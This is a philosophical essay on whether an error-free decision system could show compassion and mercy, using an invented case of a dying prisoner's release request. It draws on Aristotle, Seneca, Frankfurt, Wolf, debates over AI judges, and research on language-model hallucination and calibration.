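# Whether a System Incapable of Error Can Act with Compassion in High-Stakes Decisions

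## What "incapable of error" and "compassion" mean

Compassion is concern for someone who suffers, together with a wish to help. Philosophers disagree about what a being must be like to have it, particularly whether the being's own weakness plays any part. This disagreement is easy to overlook because every compassionate person anyone has met also makes mistakes, but it becomes clear when we imagine a decision-maker that makes none. It matters most in decisions about liberty, medical treatment and life, where people want the decision-maker to be both accurate and compassionate.

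Take an invented case. A man is eleven years into a twenty-year sentence for killing a shopkeeper during a robbery. He has pancreatic cancer, the prison doctor gives him about five months, and he asks to spend them at his sister's house. The shopkeeper's daughter has written to oppose it. He can still walk and he still has a temper, so there is some chance that he will hurt someone before he dies. Nobody can make good a wrong refusal after his death, and a wrong release might cost another life. The decision falls to a computer system that cannot err. It believes nothing false about him, draws no bad inference and cannot make the wrong choice. ("Believes" is shorthand for what the system takes as true when it decides. Whether a machine has beliefs in the full sense is a further question.)

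### Compassion and the words near it

Compassion has three parts: recognising that another person is suffering, caring about it for that person's sake, and being moved to help. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum divides it differently, into judgments about the sufferer and their trouble. The word's Latin root means "to suffer with", which none of the three parts requires, and part of the dispute is about whether the definition should require it.

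Each part of the definition excludes something that falls short of compassion. Even a soft-hearted warder has no compassion for the prisoner if he thinks the man is faking, because he does not recognise the pain. A cruel warder recognises the pain but enjoys it. The prison accountant, who wants the man out because cancer drugs are expensive, is moved to do what would help him, but not out of concern for him. A visitor who is sorry for him but is not moved to help has something closer to a sad mood. Being moved to help does not require success, or even the power to act, so the sister's compassion is complete even though she can do nothing about the sentence.

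Compassion differs from empathy, which is imagining or sharing what another person goes through. A cruel prison guard may be good at empathy because it helps him work out what will hurt. A hospice nurse may have stopped sharing her patients' distress years ago and still care for them devotedly. "Pity" is the older word for compassion in English translations of Aristotle, Aquinas and Rousseau, where it has none of the condescension it implies today.

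Mercy is treating someone in one's power less harshly than one is entitled to, out of concern for that person. The sister can have compassion for the prisoner but cannot show him mercy, because she has no power over him. Mercy also requires having the right to treat the person more harshly. If the law entitled every dying prisoner to go home, the system would owe him his release, and granting it would not be mercy.

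Acting with compassion also differs from producing the outcome a compassionate person would have chosen. The accountant's signature sends the prisoner to the same house as a compassionate governor's would, and a coin toss could do the same. A compassionate governor who knew that the prisoner had once broken his sister's arm might instead keep him in prison and arrange for her to sit with him there. So the number of dying prisoners the error-free system releases does not show whether it acts with compassion.

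### Four ways to get the case wrong

A factual error is a false belief about how things are or what will happen. For example, the system mistakes a slow-growing tumour for a fast-growing one and predicts that the man has five months to live when he has five years. Faulty reasoning can start from true beliefs. Suppose that most of the ex-prisoners who committed a violent crime last year had left prison early. A system would reason badly if it concluded that most prisoners who leave early commit a violent crime, since perhaps three thousand left early and only six did so. A moral error is a wrong judgment about what matters, or a wrong choice. The system might have every fact right but give the man's pain no weight because he is a murderer. In failed execution, the decision is right but is carried out wrongly, as when the system orders the man's release and a transmission fault frees another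 prisoner with the same surname.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) distinguished two kinds of error while discussing a list of things people said no machine could ever do, which included "be kind" and "make mistakes". He thought the claim about mistakes confused errors of functioning with errors of conclusion. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine outputs a false statement. Only "abstract machines", which Turing described as mathematical fictions, are free of errors of functioning, and they are free of them by definition. Any machine whose output means something can make errors of conclusion. A machine that generalises from observed cases will sometimes reach a false result even when every part is working.

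Turing's two categories have no obvious place for moral error. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) divide the mistakes of an artificial moral agent into Instrumental Mistakes, which come from false or incomplete beliefs about the world, and Mistakes of Intention, which concern the agent's goals or the limits on how it may pursue them. If the system aimed to empty prison beds, its goal would be mistaken. If it aimed to ease the man's pain and sedated him against his will until he died, it would be mistaken about the limits. Badea and Artus point out that even an agent with excellent sensors and common sense might still commit Mistakes of Intention.

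A decision-maker is error-free if, within its field, it cannot believe falsely, reason badly or choose wrongly. It also cannot fail to carry out its choices if we assume, as Turing noted philosophers like to do, that the machinery works. This definition requires far more than very accurate prediction. It assumes that some choices really are wrong. Someone who thinks moral judgments are neither true nor false would need a weaker definition, perhaps a system whose choices never depart from the values people would hold after full reflection. The definition does not imply that every case has a single right answer. Release and refusal may both be defensible for this prisoner. The system could then choose either without error, and its accuracy would not determine which one it chose.

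### Never wrong, unable to be wrong, and all-knowing

A parole board that has decided all forty of its cases correctly has never erred, but it could have. It may have been lucky, or the next case may bring out a prejudice that the first forty did not. A system incapable of error differs from that board even if their records are identical, because it would decide every possible case correctly. It can still grant or refuse release, and either decision would take effect, but its judgment never leads it to choose the wrong one.

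Being unable to err is also different from knowing everything, since a system that knows very little can easily avoid errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes one made up of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, adds 3 and 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything outside its range. OpenAI's companion page, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some real-world questions have no answer that anyone could find. Whether the prisoner will hurt someone may be one of those questions.

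A system that answers questions can avoid error by saying "I don't know", but a system that decides about the prisoner has to act on a probability, because if it declines to decide, he stays in his cell and dies there.

If the system estimates a 10 per cent chance that a prisoner will hurt someone, releases him, and he does hurt someone, that outcome does not show that the system made a mistake. The test for such forecasts is calibration, which Kalai and colleagues explain with a weather-forecasting example from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. When a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about one in ten of those days. Similarly, if the system gives 10 per cent for each of a hundred prisoners and about ten of them, including this man, hurt someone, the figure was right.

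A calibrated system may still fail to distinguish between individuals, though. If one in ten dying prisoners did hurt someone, a system with no information about individuals would be calibrated if it gave 10 per cent for every one of them. It would give the same estimate for a man who cannot lift a cup as for one who can throw a punch. (Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that a language model can meet their own, weaker calibration condition by treating every string of text as equally likely, even if it has learned nothing about the language.) An error-free system has to be calibrated and also use whatever it can learn about the individual case. Even without error, it will sometimes release a man who does harm.

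### Fallible and vulnerable

Fallibility is the capacity to be mistaken or to do wrong, and vulnerability is the capacity to be harmed or to suffer loss. Human beings always have both, and talk of human "weakness" or "limits" tends to conflate them, but either can exist without the other. A chess program can blunder away its queen without being harmed, so it is fallible but not vulnerable. A judge who could not get a case wrong would still be vulnerable, because she could have the same cancer as the prisoner and lose sleep over it.

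Turing quotes a 1949 oration by a Professor Jefferson, who listed feelings that he said no mechanism could have, including grief when its valves fuse and misery at its own mistakes. Misery at a mistake requires both the capacity to err and the capacity to be hurt. A system that cannot err will never have mistakes to be miserable about, but it might or might not be able to grieve over its valves. An argument that compassion requires knowing what it is to be hurt is therefore about vulnerability, and the infallible judge with cancer would meet that requirement.

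### Why the error-free system is an idealisation

No existing AI system is free of error, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone could build an error-free one for a decision as open-ended as the prisoner's case.

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 (a copy of the typescript is in the Turing Archive), Turing discussed a planned computer, the ACE, and answered an objection from logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods and eventually find the answer. Turing replied that one could let the machine give occasional wrong answers instead. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and people overlook these mistakes and give them another chance,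 but would probably show the machine no mercy. He therefore said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* reads the remark as a defence of machines, because Gödel's theorem no longer sets mathematicians apart from computers once one admits that mathematicians err. The remark concerns only mathematical proof. The argument behind it rules out a machine that answers every mathematical question correctly, but it allows an infallible machine that sometimes gives no answer.

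Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make more everyday errors. Kalai and colleagues asked one, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such answers, known as "hallucinations", to two causes.

One source of error is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the statistical distribution of a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't seen often enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model will then make errors at a predictable rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

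The other cause is grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

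points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, and answering pays only above 90 per cent confidence. They allow that the ideal penalty might reflect the real harm of a mistake, and call that impractical, because the harm varies with the problem and the user. Someone still has to judge how bad each mistake would be. That judgment is partly moral, and a model could get it wrong with its statistics in perfect order.

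Language models have improved, but even state-of-the-art systems still hallucinate, according to the version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) that *Nature* published in May. Research on teaching models to abstain, such as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), has to balance answering more questions against making fewer errors.

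Researchers dispute whether error is unavoidable in principle. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that only base models, which have completed just the first stage of training, are bound to err, since a model can abstain. The two claims look compatible, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the correct answer, which would seem to include "I don't know."

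A theorem in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) recalls Turing's remark, although its setting is quite different. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can learn to produce valid sentences if its errors must eventually stop, but one can succeed if they continue forever at a rate that shrinks to zero. Theorems in this area can also use a definition of error that is far removed from being wrong about whether a dying man should go home. In the framework behind *Innovation* (2026), a model that learns from Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

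The obstacle to ruling out moral error is different. Badea and Artus draw on Wittgenstein's claim that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. The rule "Release the dying unless they are dangerous" does not specify how near death someone must be, how much danger is too much, or who must be in danger, and any further rule that settled those points would also need interpreting. They conclude that nobody can exhaustively program a perfectly moral agent in advance. This is an argument against building moral infallibility out of rules, but it leaves open whether an agent could have it by some other route, and Badea and Artus themselves suggest aiming at a virtuous character instead.

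The supposition is still useful because it tests whether compassion depends on being able to err. Some writers hold that compassion has moral meaning only because those who show it are limited beings who can suffer, do wrong and be mistaken, so an error-free system could at best imitate it. Others hold that compassion means understanding suffering and caring about it, so a system that did both could act with compassion towards the prisoner and never be wrong about him.

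## The argument that compassion needs shared weakness

An error-free system has very little in common with a dying prisoner, and some writers think a gap like this rules out compassion. One reason they give is that compassion requires exposure to the same sort of suffering, and the system will never lie ill in a prison hospital. The other is that compassion requires being the sort of creature that also does wrong, and the system has never committed a robbery or even lost its temper. Both ideas are ancient, and two American law professors have recently drawn on them to argue against handing criminal judgment to machines, however accurate the machines become.

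### Pity and the expectation of harm

In his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defined pity as pain at the sight of a destructive or painful evil that befalls someone who does not deserve it, and that we might expect to befall ourselves or a friend soon. He concluded that two kinds of people feel no pity. People completely ruined by misfortune believe the worst has already happened to them. People who think themselves immensely fortunate feel something closer to insolence, he says, because they believe they have every good thing, including safety from harm.

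People who feel pity have some reason to feel exposed. They have come through a disaster, are old and have seen a good deal, are timid, or are educated enough to take a long view. Having parents, children or a wife also helps, because harm could easily come to them. But people who feel so exposed that they panic think only about themselves. Aristotle repeats a story about the Egyptian king Amasis, who did not weep when he saw his son led off to death but did weep when he saw a friend begging. The friend's trouble was pitiful, but the son's was terrible, and terror tends to drive out pity.

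Rousseau wrote in *Emile* (1762), his book on education, that kings have no pity for their subjects because they never expect to be ordinary men, and that the rich are hard on the poor because they do not fear becoming poor. He also could not see how a being that needed nothing could love anything. In an earlier work, he called pity "appropriate to beings as weak and subject to as many ills as we are" (quoted in Warner, 2016, *Pity and Human Weakness*, a chapter on Rousseau's moral psychology).

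In Warner's account of this kind of pity, someone who pities sees that he is like the sufferer, because the same misfortune could in principle happen to him, and also unlike the sufferer, because it has not. On Warner's reading, pity mostly restrains people. Rousseau wanted them to strive for moral greatness, but he knew that such striving also breeds false pride and fanaticism. Pity softens the striving by reminding people that they share the imperfection of those who suffer, and often of those who are guilty. Someone who accepts this account would have reason to fear a judge with high standards and no weaknesses.

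Pity in this sense differs from compassion, however, because compassion includes being moved to help. Warner discusses two critics of Rousseau. Richard Boyd says that pity turns people into voyeurs who watch suffering and do nothing, and Clifford Orwin says that it lowers their moral ambitions. Warner replies that Rousseau expected the energy for action to come from something other than pity. If that is right, the feeling that depends on shared weakness mainly restrains cruelty, and a compassionate judge would need another motive to help.

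The examples also count less against an error-free system than they seem to, because the hard-hearted people in them are wrong about themselves. Nobody keeps every good thing forever. Rousseau's king could lose his throne, and he will certainly fall ill one day. An error-free system would not make the king's mistake, because it would know whether it could be harmed. But Aristotle requires only that the person who pities *suppose* that harm may come, and a human being can be wrong about this. A hypochondriac governor in perfect health might pity the prisoner because he is sure that he has the same cancer. A system that cannot hold false beliefs could meet Aristotle's condition only if it really were vulnerable.

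Aristotle also allows for harm to "some friend of ours", so a system that could not be harmed itself could still meet his condition if it had vulnerable friends. This exception is awkward for the argument, because a system with a friend in the relevant sense would already care about someone for that person's sake. If it could care about the friend in this way without being open to harm itself, it is hard to see why it could not care about the prisoner too.

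The next chapter of the *Rhetoric* raises a similar difficulty. Aristotle defines indignation there as pain at someone's undeserved good fortune, and says that it comes from the same good character as pity. He adds that people ascribe indignation even to the gods because whatever is undeserved is unjust. The gods presumably have nothing to fear from another's undeserved good fortune. If its injustice is still enough to pain them, one would expect undeserved misfortune to pain them for the same reason. Only the requirement of exposure rules this out, and Aristotle supports it mainly by pointing to the people who do and do not feel pity. Aquinas and, much later, Martha Nussbaum looked for an account of compassion without this requirement.

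Those observations may well be accurate for human beings, which psychologists can test, but they do not make exposure look like a good qualification for a judge. According to Aristotle, we pity people who resemble us in age, character, social standing or birth, because their misfortunes seem more likely to happen to us. A parole board whose compassion worked this way would feel more for a dying accountant than for a dying robber.

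### "We have all done wrong"

Aristotle's pity is for undeserved misfortune. It covers the prisoner's cancer, but it offers him nothing as a man who killed a shopkeeper. Seneca, the Roman Stoic philosopher, took up the guilty in *On Clemency*, which he addressed to the young emperor Nero. We have all done wrong, he wrote, some of us seriously and some in trifles. Some did it deliberately. Others acted on impulse, or let another person's wickedness carry them along, or had good intentions and did not stand by them firmly enough. We shall go on doing wrong to the end of our days, and few prosecutors are free from blame. (The wording of the translation is in Residua's *Right to the End of Our Days* (2011), a post on a personal website.)

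At least three arguments connect shared weakness to mercy. One is that a person who has needed pardon cannot fairly be stingy with it. Another is that someone who once went along with bad company knows how it happens, and will not assume that the prisoner set out that night to kill.

The third is solidarity. On this view, to forgive is to stand beside the wrongdoer as another morally frail person, and the meaning of the act depends on who performs it. Suppose a man who has started drinking again goes to his doctor, and then to a friend who has been sober for six years after several relapses. The doctor may be kinder and better informed, but only the friend can tell him "I've done that too". If mercy has to be like the friend's remark, an error-free system could never show it, because it does not share the wrongdoer's frailty. It could send the prisoner to his sister's house, but only as an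 outsider doing him a favour.

This argument relies more on fallibility than Aristotle's did, since his required only that the judge be open to harm. But the example also limits the argument from solidarity, because nobody would conclude that the doctor lacks compassion for her patient just because she has never had a drinking problem. The friend's fellow feeling is valuable, and it may be the only thing that helps some people, but it is an addition to compassion as defined here.

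Seneca did not think that a guilty past reliably makes anyone merciful. He says he would not be surprised if the person most reluctant to grant pardon were the one who had most often had reason to ask for it. He then imagines a man close to the Stoic ideal of the sage, who has cleansed his mind so completely that nothing can confound or betray him any more. He points out that even this man reached blamelessness through doing wrong.

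The blameless man can no longer do wrong, but like everyone else he has done wrong in the past, and he can remember what it was like. Suppose an error-free system had a similar past. For its first three years it refused every dying prisoner who applied, and it has since recognized that this was wrong. If it could look back on those refusals as its own, it would meet Seneca's condition, even though it cannot err now. Seneca's argument therefore excludes, at most, a judge who has never done wrong, such as a system that was perfect from its first day.

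Seneca gives another reason to value mercy near the beginning of *On Clemency*. He tells Nero that everyone, however confident of his own innocence, is glad of a clemency "ready to make allowance for human errors", meaning the errors of Nero's subjects. Malcolm Bull similarly argues in The Irish Times' *Why humans need mercy more than justice to survive* that nobody can fend off every threat all the time, so each of us survives because other people do not use their full power to harm us. Both points explain why people need mercy from those with power over them, but leave open what the powerful must be like to give it, just as a patient's illness explains why he needs a doctor without implying that the doctor should be ill.

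### A judge who could stand trial

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) make likeness between judge and judged a condition for judging. They begin by setting aside the usual defence of human judges, which is that although machines increasingly outperform human experts, people still catch errors, some of them disastrous, that machines miss. They find this defence plausible for now but expect it to weaken as the technology improves.

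Other defences of human judges also appeal to results. *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion* (Simon, 2026) argues that a legal system without human judges would lose the benefits of lawful discretion, such as the gradual development of the law and equitable solutions to practical problems. Someone could answer Simon by building a machine that delivered those benefits. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want an objection that would still apply to such a machine, so they look for something wrong with a robot judge that decides better than a human judge.

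They argue from democratic equality that people who make decisions should themselves be subject to the effects of those decisions, and that the parties should, in a meaningful sense, always have been able to change places. They call this "role-reversibility". Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2019, quotes their account of what each side ought to be able to say. The judge should be able to say that the decision applies constraints "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that someone else just happens to be answering to them this time. The person on trial should be able to say that citizens run this process themselves, and that someone else just happens to be running it today.

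Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors come from the same public as the defendant and live under the same criminal law after the trial. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that jurors respond to the act of judging as human beings, and that this helps the legal system recognise the burden judgment places on people. They do not claim that juries arose for this reason or that jurors know right from wrong better than officials do, and a jury may well reach the same verdict as a professional judge.

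This argument makes two separate claims. The first is that someone who could be in the dock will pay serious attention to the defendant's side. Pasquale stresses this claim. He objects that a robot judge cannot experience punishment as a human being would, and says that litigants should be able to plead their case to someone who understands "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison. This claim is close to Aristotle's point about exposure, and it concerns vulnerability. The second claim is about self-government and does not depend on compassion. A juror who loathes robbers and wants the prisoner to die in his cell still meets its condition, because he too could end up on trial.

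Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also say that the law will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. They offer the remark to "the sci-fi enthusiasts among us", but it helps clarify what their argument requires. A robot qualifies as a judge once it can face judgment, even if it cannot judge badly.

Role-reversibility, the requirement that a judge could herself be judged, requires her to be fallible only if the rest of the legal system is perfect. A judge who could not make a mistake in court might still drive home drunk and be put on trial for it. Even if she could not do wrong anywhere, she could still end up on trial, because the police arrest the wrong people and witnesses lie. She would be safe from conviction only if every court were infallible too. The law would then threaten only people who can do wrong, which would exclude a faultless judge.

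### From role-reversibility to mercy

The 2019 argument is about who has the right to judge. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect it to mercy. They restate role-reversibility as a reason to keep "certain spheres" of judgment human even if machines become better in every utilitarian sense. This leaves room for machine judgment in other spheres, and perhaps for cases in which a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the reason. They then place the idea in a line of thinking about criminal justice that runs from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. They conclude more strongly that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, which is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, "even in principle".

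Even if role-reversibility "facilitates" mercy, it does not follow that mercy is "impossible" without it. A good night's sleep facilitates patience, but people are sometimes patient without one. The argument needs a further premise, either that only role-reversibility can produce mercy or that leniency counts as mercy only when it comes from someone who could have been in the other person's place. The second premise resembles the solidarity argument, and it would make the conclusion true of any machine that could never stand trial. But it would also exclude some familiar cases of mercy. Seneca wrote *On Clemency* to praise and encourage mercy in Nero, an emperor whom no subject was going to put on trial, so under this premise he was urging Nero to do something impossible.

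Henderson has since defended pardons, another kind of mercy from above (*In Defense of Pardons*, 2025). He admits that they fit poorly with his own theory, because a single member of the elite overrides the will of the people. But he argues that criminal justice in the United States is at present "woefully non-role-reversible" and so needs pardons as a source of mercy. Given the human tendency to anger, it might need them even if it became properly role-reversible. This means that people who could easily change places with the defendant may still refuse him mercy, and that someone placed well above them may have to supply it.

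One of Henderson's two main examples is the biblical story of Jonah. Jonah disobeys God, spends three days inside a fish, and gets a second chance. He then warns the city of Nineveh that God will destroy it. When the city repents and God spares it, Jonah is furious. He has done wrong and received mercy, so he meets the conditions for compassion in Seneca's argument, yet he wants the city destroyed. God shows the city mercy even though he shares none of its weakness and could never be in its position. Someone who believes compassion needs shared weakness could reply that divine mercy is a special case, but an error-free system is a special case too.

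Brennan-Marquez made a milder claim in a February 2026 lecture. The summary in UConn Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* describes the merciful side of judgment as "far harder to automate", whereas the 2023 article called automating it impossible. His reason is also different, namely that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. That would be an obstacle for any system that worked purely by applying legal rules, whether or not it could suffer, do wrong or stand trial.

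### Whether something else could do the same job

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when the judges are human. He calls it a formal ideal, one about how the process is set up, and argues that it serves substantive ends. If AI judges could achieve those ends in another way, role-reversibility might no longer be necessary. He thinks disruptive technologies in general can separate a formal ideal from its purpose after the two have gone together for so long that nobody asked which of them matters.

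A restaurant might require its cooks to eat what they serve, because a cook who has to eat the fish will check that it is fresh. If the restaurant could guarantee that all its fish was fresh, the rule would lose its point. Similarly, a human judge who could never be subject to the law might grow careless about what prison is like, or lenient towards friends. An error-free system would do neither, since both are errors. So where the purpose is to get decisions right, Afrouzi's reply works especially well if we assume the judge is error-free.

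According to Pasquale, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it does nothing for accuracy. If citizens ruling themselves is valuable in its own right, a perfect outsider cannot provide it, however good its decisions are. Afrouzi can deny that this value exists, or say that it is small, but he cannot say that a machine would secure it by other means. He can say this about compassion, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, and a means to mercy can have substitutes.

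In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi opposes AI judges. He argues that even a system that accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide would get its answers from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not from the kind of reasons that a valid judicial decision requires. This objection applies to a machine that reaches the right answer in the wrong way. An error-free system by definition does not reason badly, so the objection would not apply to it unless machines could reason only from correlations.

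### Tempted, yet without sin

The Letter to the Hebrews, in the New Testament, describes someone who is vulnerable but has done no wrong. It compares Jesus to a high priest, who approaches God on the people's behalf, and reassures readers that he can sympathise with their weaknesses because he has been tempted in every way, as they are, yet has not sinned (4:15). They can therefore approach God with confidence and expect mercy. Readers who do not share the Christian faith can still use this as a test case by asking whether the description makes sense.

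If it does, compassion does not require a guilty past. The writer bases the priest's sympathy on what he has been through and does not treat his innocence as an obstacle. The priest meets Aristotle's condition, because he was as vulnerable to pain and death as anyone. He also meets Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's condition, since according to the Gospels he stood trial and was executed. Only the solidarity argument counts against him, because he cannot say "I've done that too".

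A few verses later the same writer describes an ordinary high priest, who can deal gently with ignorant and wayward people because he is subject to weakness himself, and who has to offer sacrifices for his own sins as well as theirs (5:2–3). This is nearly Seneca's argument. The writer evidently thought that a priest could learn gentleness from his own failings, but that a priest without failings could be just as sympathetic. On that view, a person can learn what wrongdoers struggle with by being tempted as well as by doing wrong.

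The example leaves open whether Jesus could have sinned, because "without sin" means only that he never did. Christian theologians have long disputed the question. The error-free system cannot choose wrongly at all, so if temptation requires a real possibility of giving in, the system could never be tempted and would lack the experience on which Hebrews bases the priest's sympathy. That requirement is doubtful, because a drinker locked in a room with no alcohol cannot relapse but may still crave a drink all night. The comparison is imperfect, since a door stops the drinker, whereas the system's own judgment would stop it. Still, it suggests that a being could feel the full pull of a wrong act that it was never going to commit.

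## The argument that compassion earns moral credit only if one could do wrong

Suppose the error-free system sends the prisoner home to his sister, and does so out of concern for him. Someone could accept all of this and still think the system deserves no credit, because it was never going to do anything else. Philosophers call the credit an agent deserves for an act its "moral worth", as distinct from the good the act does. The argument against the system runs as follows:

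1. An act has moral worth only if the agent could have done something worse instead.
2. An error-free system could not have done anything worse.
3. So nothing an error-free system does has moral worth, however kind it is.

Premise 1 uses "something worse" rather than "something else" because release and refusal may both be defensible, in which case the system could have refused without failing. Howard-Snyder (2008), in *The Puzzle of Prayers of Thanksgiving and Praise*, makes the same argument about God and holds that choosing between equally good acts earns no credit either.

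The argument's conclusion is about moral credit, which is not part of the definition of compassion. A three-year-old who brings her crying brother a blanket is too young to earn much moral credit, but she cares about him and wants to help. So even if the argument succeeds, the error-free system could still have compassion for the prisoner, though its compassion would lack the moral meaning that some writers think only limited beings can give it.

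### Excuses and effort

People who want to avoid blame often say they had no choice, or that someone made them do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects these excuses with the principle in its title, which holds that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. If having no choice cancels blame, it seems fair that it should cancel praise too. For example, a prison governor who signs a release because the prisoner's brother is pointing a gun at her has not been kind.

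The argument also appeals to people who admire effort. A prison guard who loathes a prisoner but gets up every night to bring him water seems to do something more admirable than a system for which kindness is easy. The philosopher Philippa Foot wrote in *Virtues and Vices* that "virtue is about things that are difficult for men", and the error-free system faces no difficulty like the guard's.

### Jones and the device that never fires

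In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues that the principle behind the excuses is false. He imagines that Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something, and that someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his own decision and acts out of terror, he is not responsible for the act. But if he acts on his original decision, he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have been enough to make him do it anyway. Frankfurt concludes that coercion excuses people when it explains why they acted, and that merely lacking an alternative does not excuse them.

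Jones could in principle defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the story to remove this option. A man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, watches him, and will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against it. Frankfurt lets the reader choose the method, such as a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with the brain. A handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* uses an implanted device.

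Imagine that a prisoner's friend has secretly put a device in the governor's brain that will make her sign the prisoner's release if she is about to refuse. She reads the file, feels for the man and signs, and the device never fires. She could not have refused, but she did just what she would have done without the device. Frankfurt says it would be unreasonable to withhold the praise that Jones, the man in his own example, would normally deserve, and the same seems true of the governor.

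Such stories don't convince everyone, even among compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, says that anyone whom Frankfurt persuades has fallen for a bad argument. One possible weakness in the stories is that the governor could still have *begun* to decide against release, which would have set off the device. Frankfurt grants that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes. A defender of premise 1 could say that the governor's credit depends on this small remaining freedom, which an error-free system lacks.

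The governor also differs from the system in that her device is idle, so we can ignore it when we explain what she did. The system's concern for the prisoner and its sound judgment lead it to release him, and they also make a wrong refusal impossible. Frankfurt's case gives us good reason to doubt premise 1 as a general rule, but it does not settle whether a good act earns moral credit when the same traits produce it and rule out a bad one.

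### Why praise might differ from blame

Wolf (1980) holds in *Asymmetrical freedom* that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons has the freedom that responsibility requires, even if she could not have done otherwise. But on Wolf's view, someone who does the wrong thing is responsible only if she could have done otherwise.

Suppose a man has nursed his wife through ten years of dementia, and when a neighbour asks whether he ever thought of leaving, he says "I couldn't have". The neighbour will probably admire him more for it. But if another man says he couldn't help hitting his wife, and this is true because of a brain tumour, he has an excuse. Wolf asks why anyone would want even to be capable of acting on reasons other than goodness and truth, according to *Freedom and Reason*, an essay on her work.

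Someone could explain the difference without accepting Wolf's view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* points out that we praise buildings and loyal pets, which we could not blame, and that misplaced blame strikes us as deeply unfair partly because blame is unpleasant to receive. Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, argues that even if praise and blame require the same kind of control, we need stronger reasons to think a person had it before we blame her. Perhaps, then, we are careless with praise because it does little harm, and praise for the error-free system might be like praise for a building.

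But Wolf requires the agent to do the right thing for the right reasons, and a bridge does not act for reasons. Carelessness does not explain the neighbour's reaction either. The more he learns about why the husband could not leave, the more he admires him, provided the reason is love and not, say, a lack of money, and this supports Wolf's view. If she is right, premise 1 is false for good acts, and an error-free system that released the prisoner for the prisoner's sake could earn credit for it.

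### Kindness that comes easily

People still admire effort, and *The continence of virtue*, a paper on Aristotle's ethics, examines that admiration through his contrast between virtue and self-control. At a party, a temperate person does not want a fifth drink, while a merely self-controlled person badly wants one but refuses it. Aristotle ranks the temperate person higher because her desires agree with her reason, whereas the self-controlled person's misdirected desire is itself a flaw.

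Foot asks who shows more courage, the person who wants to run away but stays or the person who does not even want to run. If difficulty is what counts, the frightened person shows more courage, and Aristotle's ranking is backwards. The same reasoning would rank a warder who loathes a prisoner as more compassionate than one who is fond of him. This is odd, because the prisoner would surely think the second warder had more compassion.

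*The continence of virtue* answers on Aristotle's behalf that the hard part is becoming virtuous. Nobody is born with full virtue. People acquire it by practising good acts, sometimes with difficulty, until they come to love what is good about them. (The paper departs from Aristotle by arguing that this work never ends, so that virtue is a mature form of self-control.) By Aristotle's account, the fond warder deserves moral credit if he worked at becoming the man he is. A system that was perfect from its first day does not obviously deserve the same credit, since it never had to work at anything.

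Long replies in *Temptation and Easy Virtue* that whether virtue comes too easily to the untempted depends both on their past circumstances and on what they would have done in different ones. Suppose the system would have released the prisoner even if the authorities would have shut it down for doing so. Then it was luck that its kindness required no sacrifice this time.

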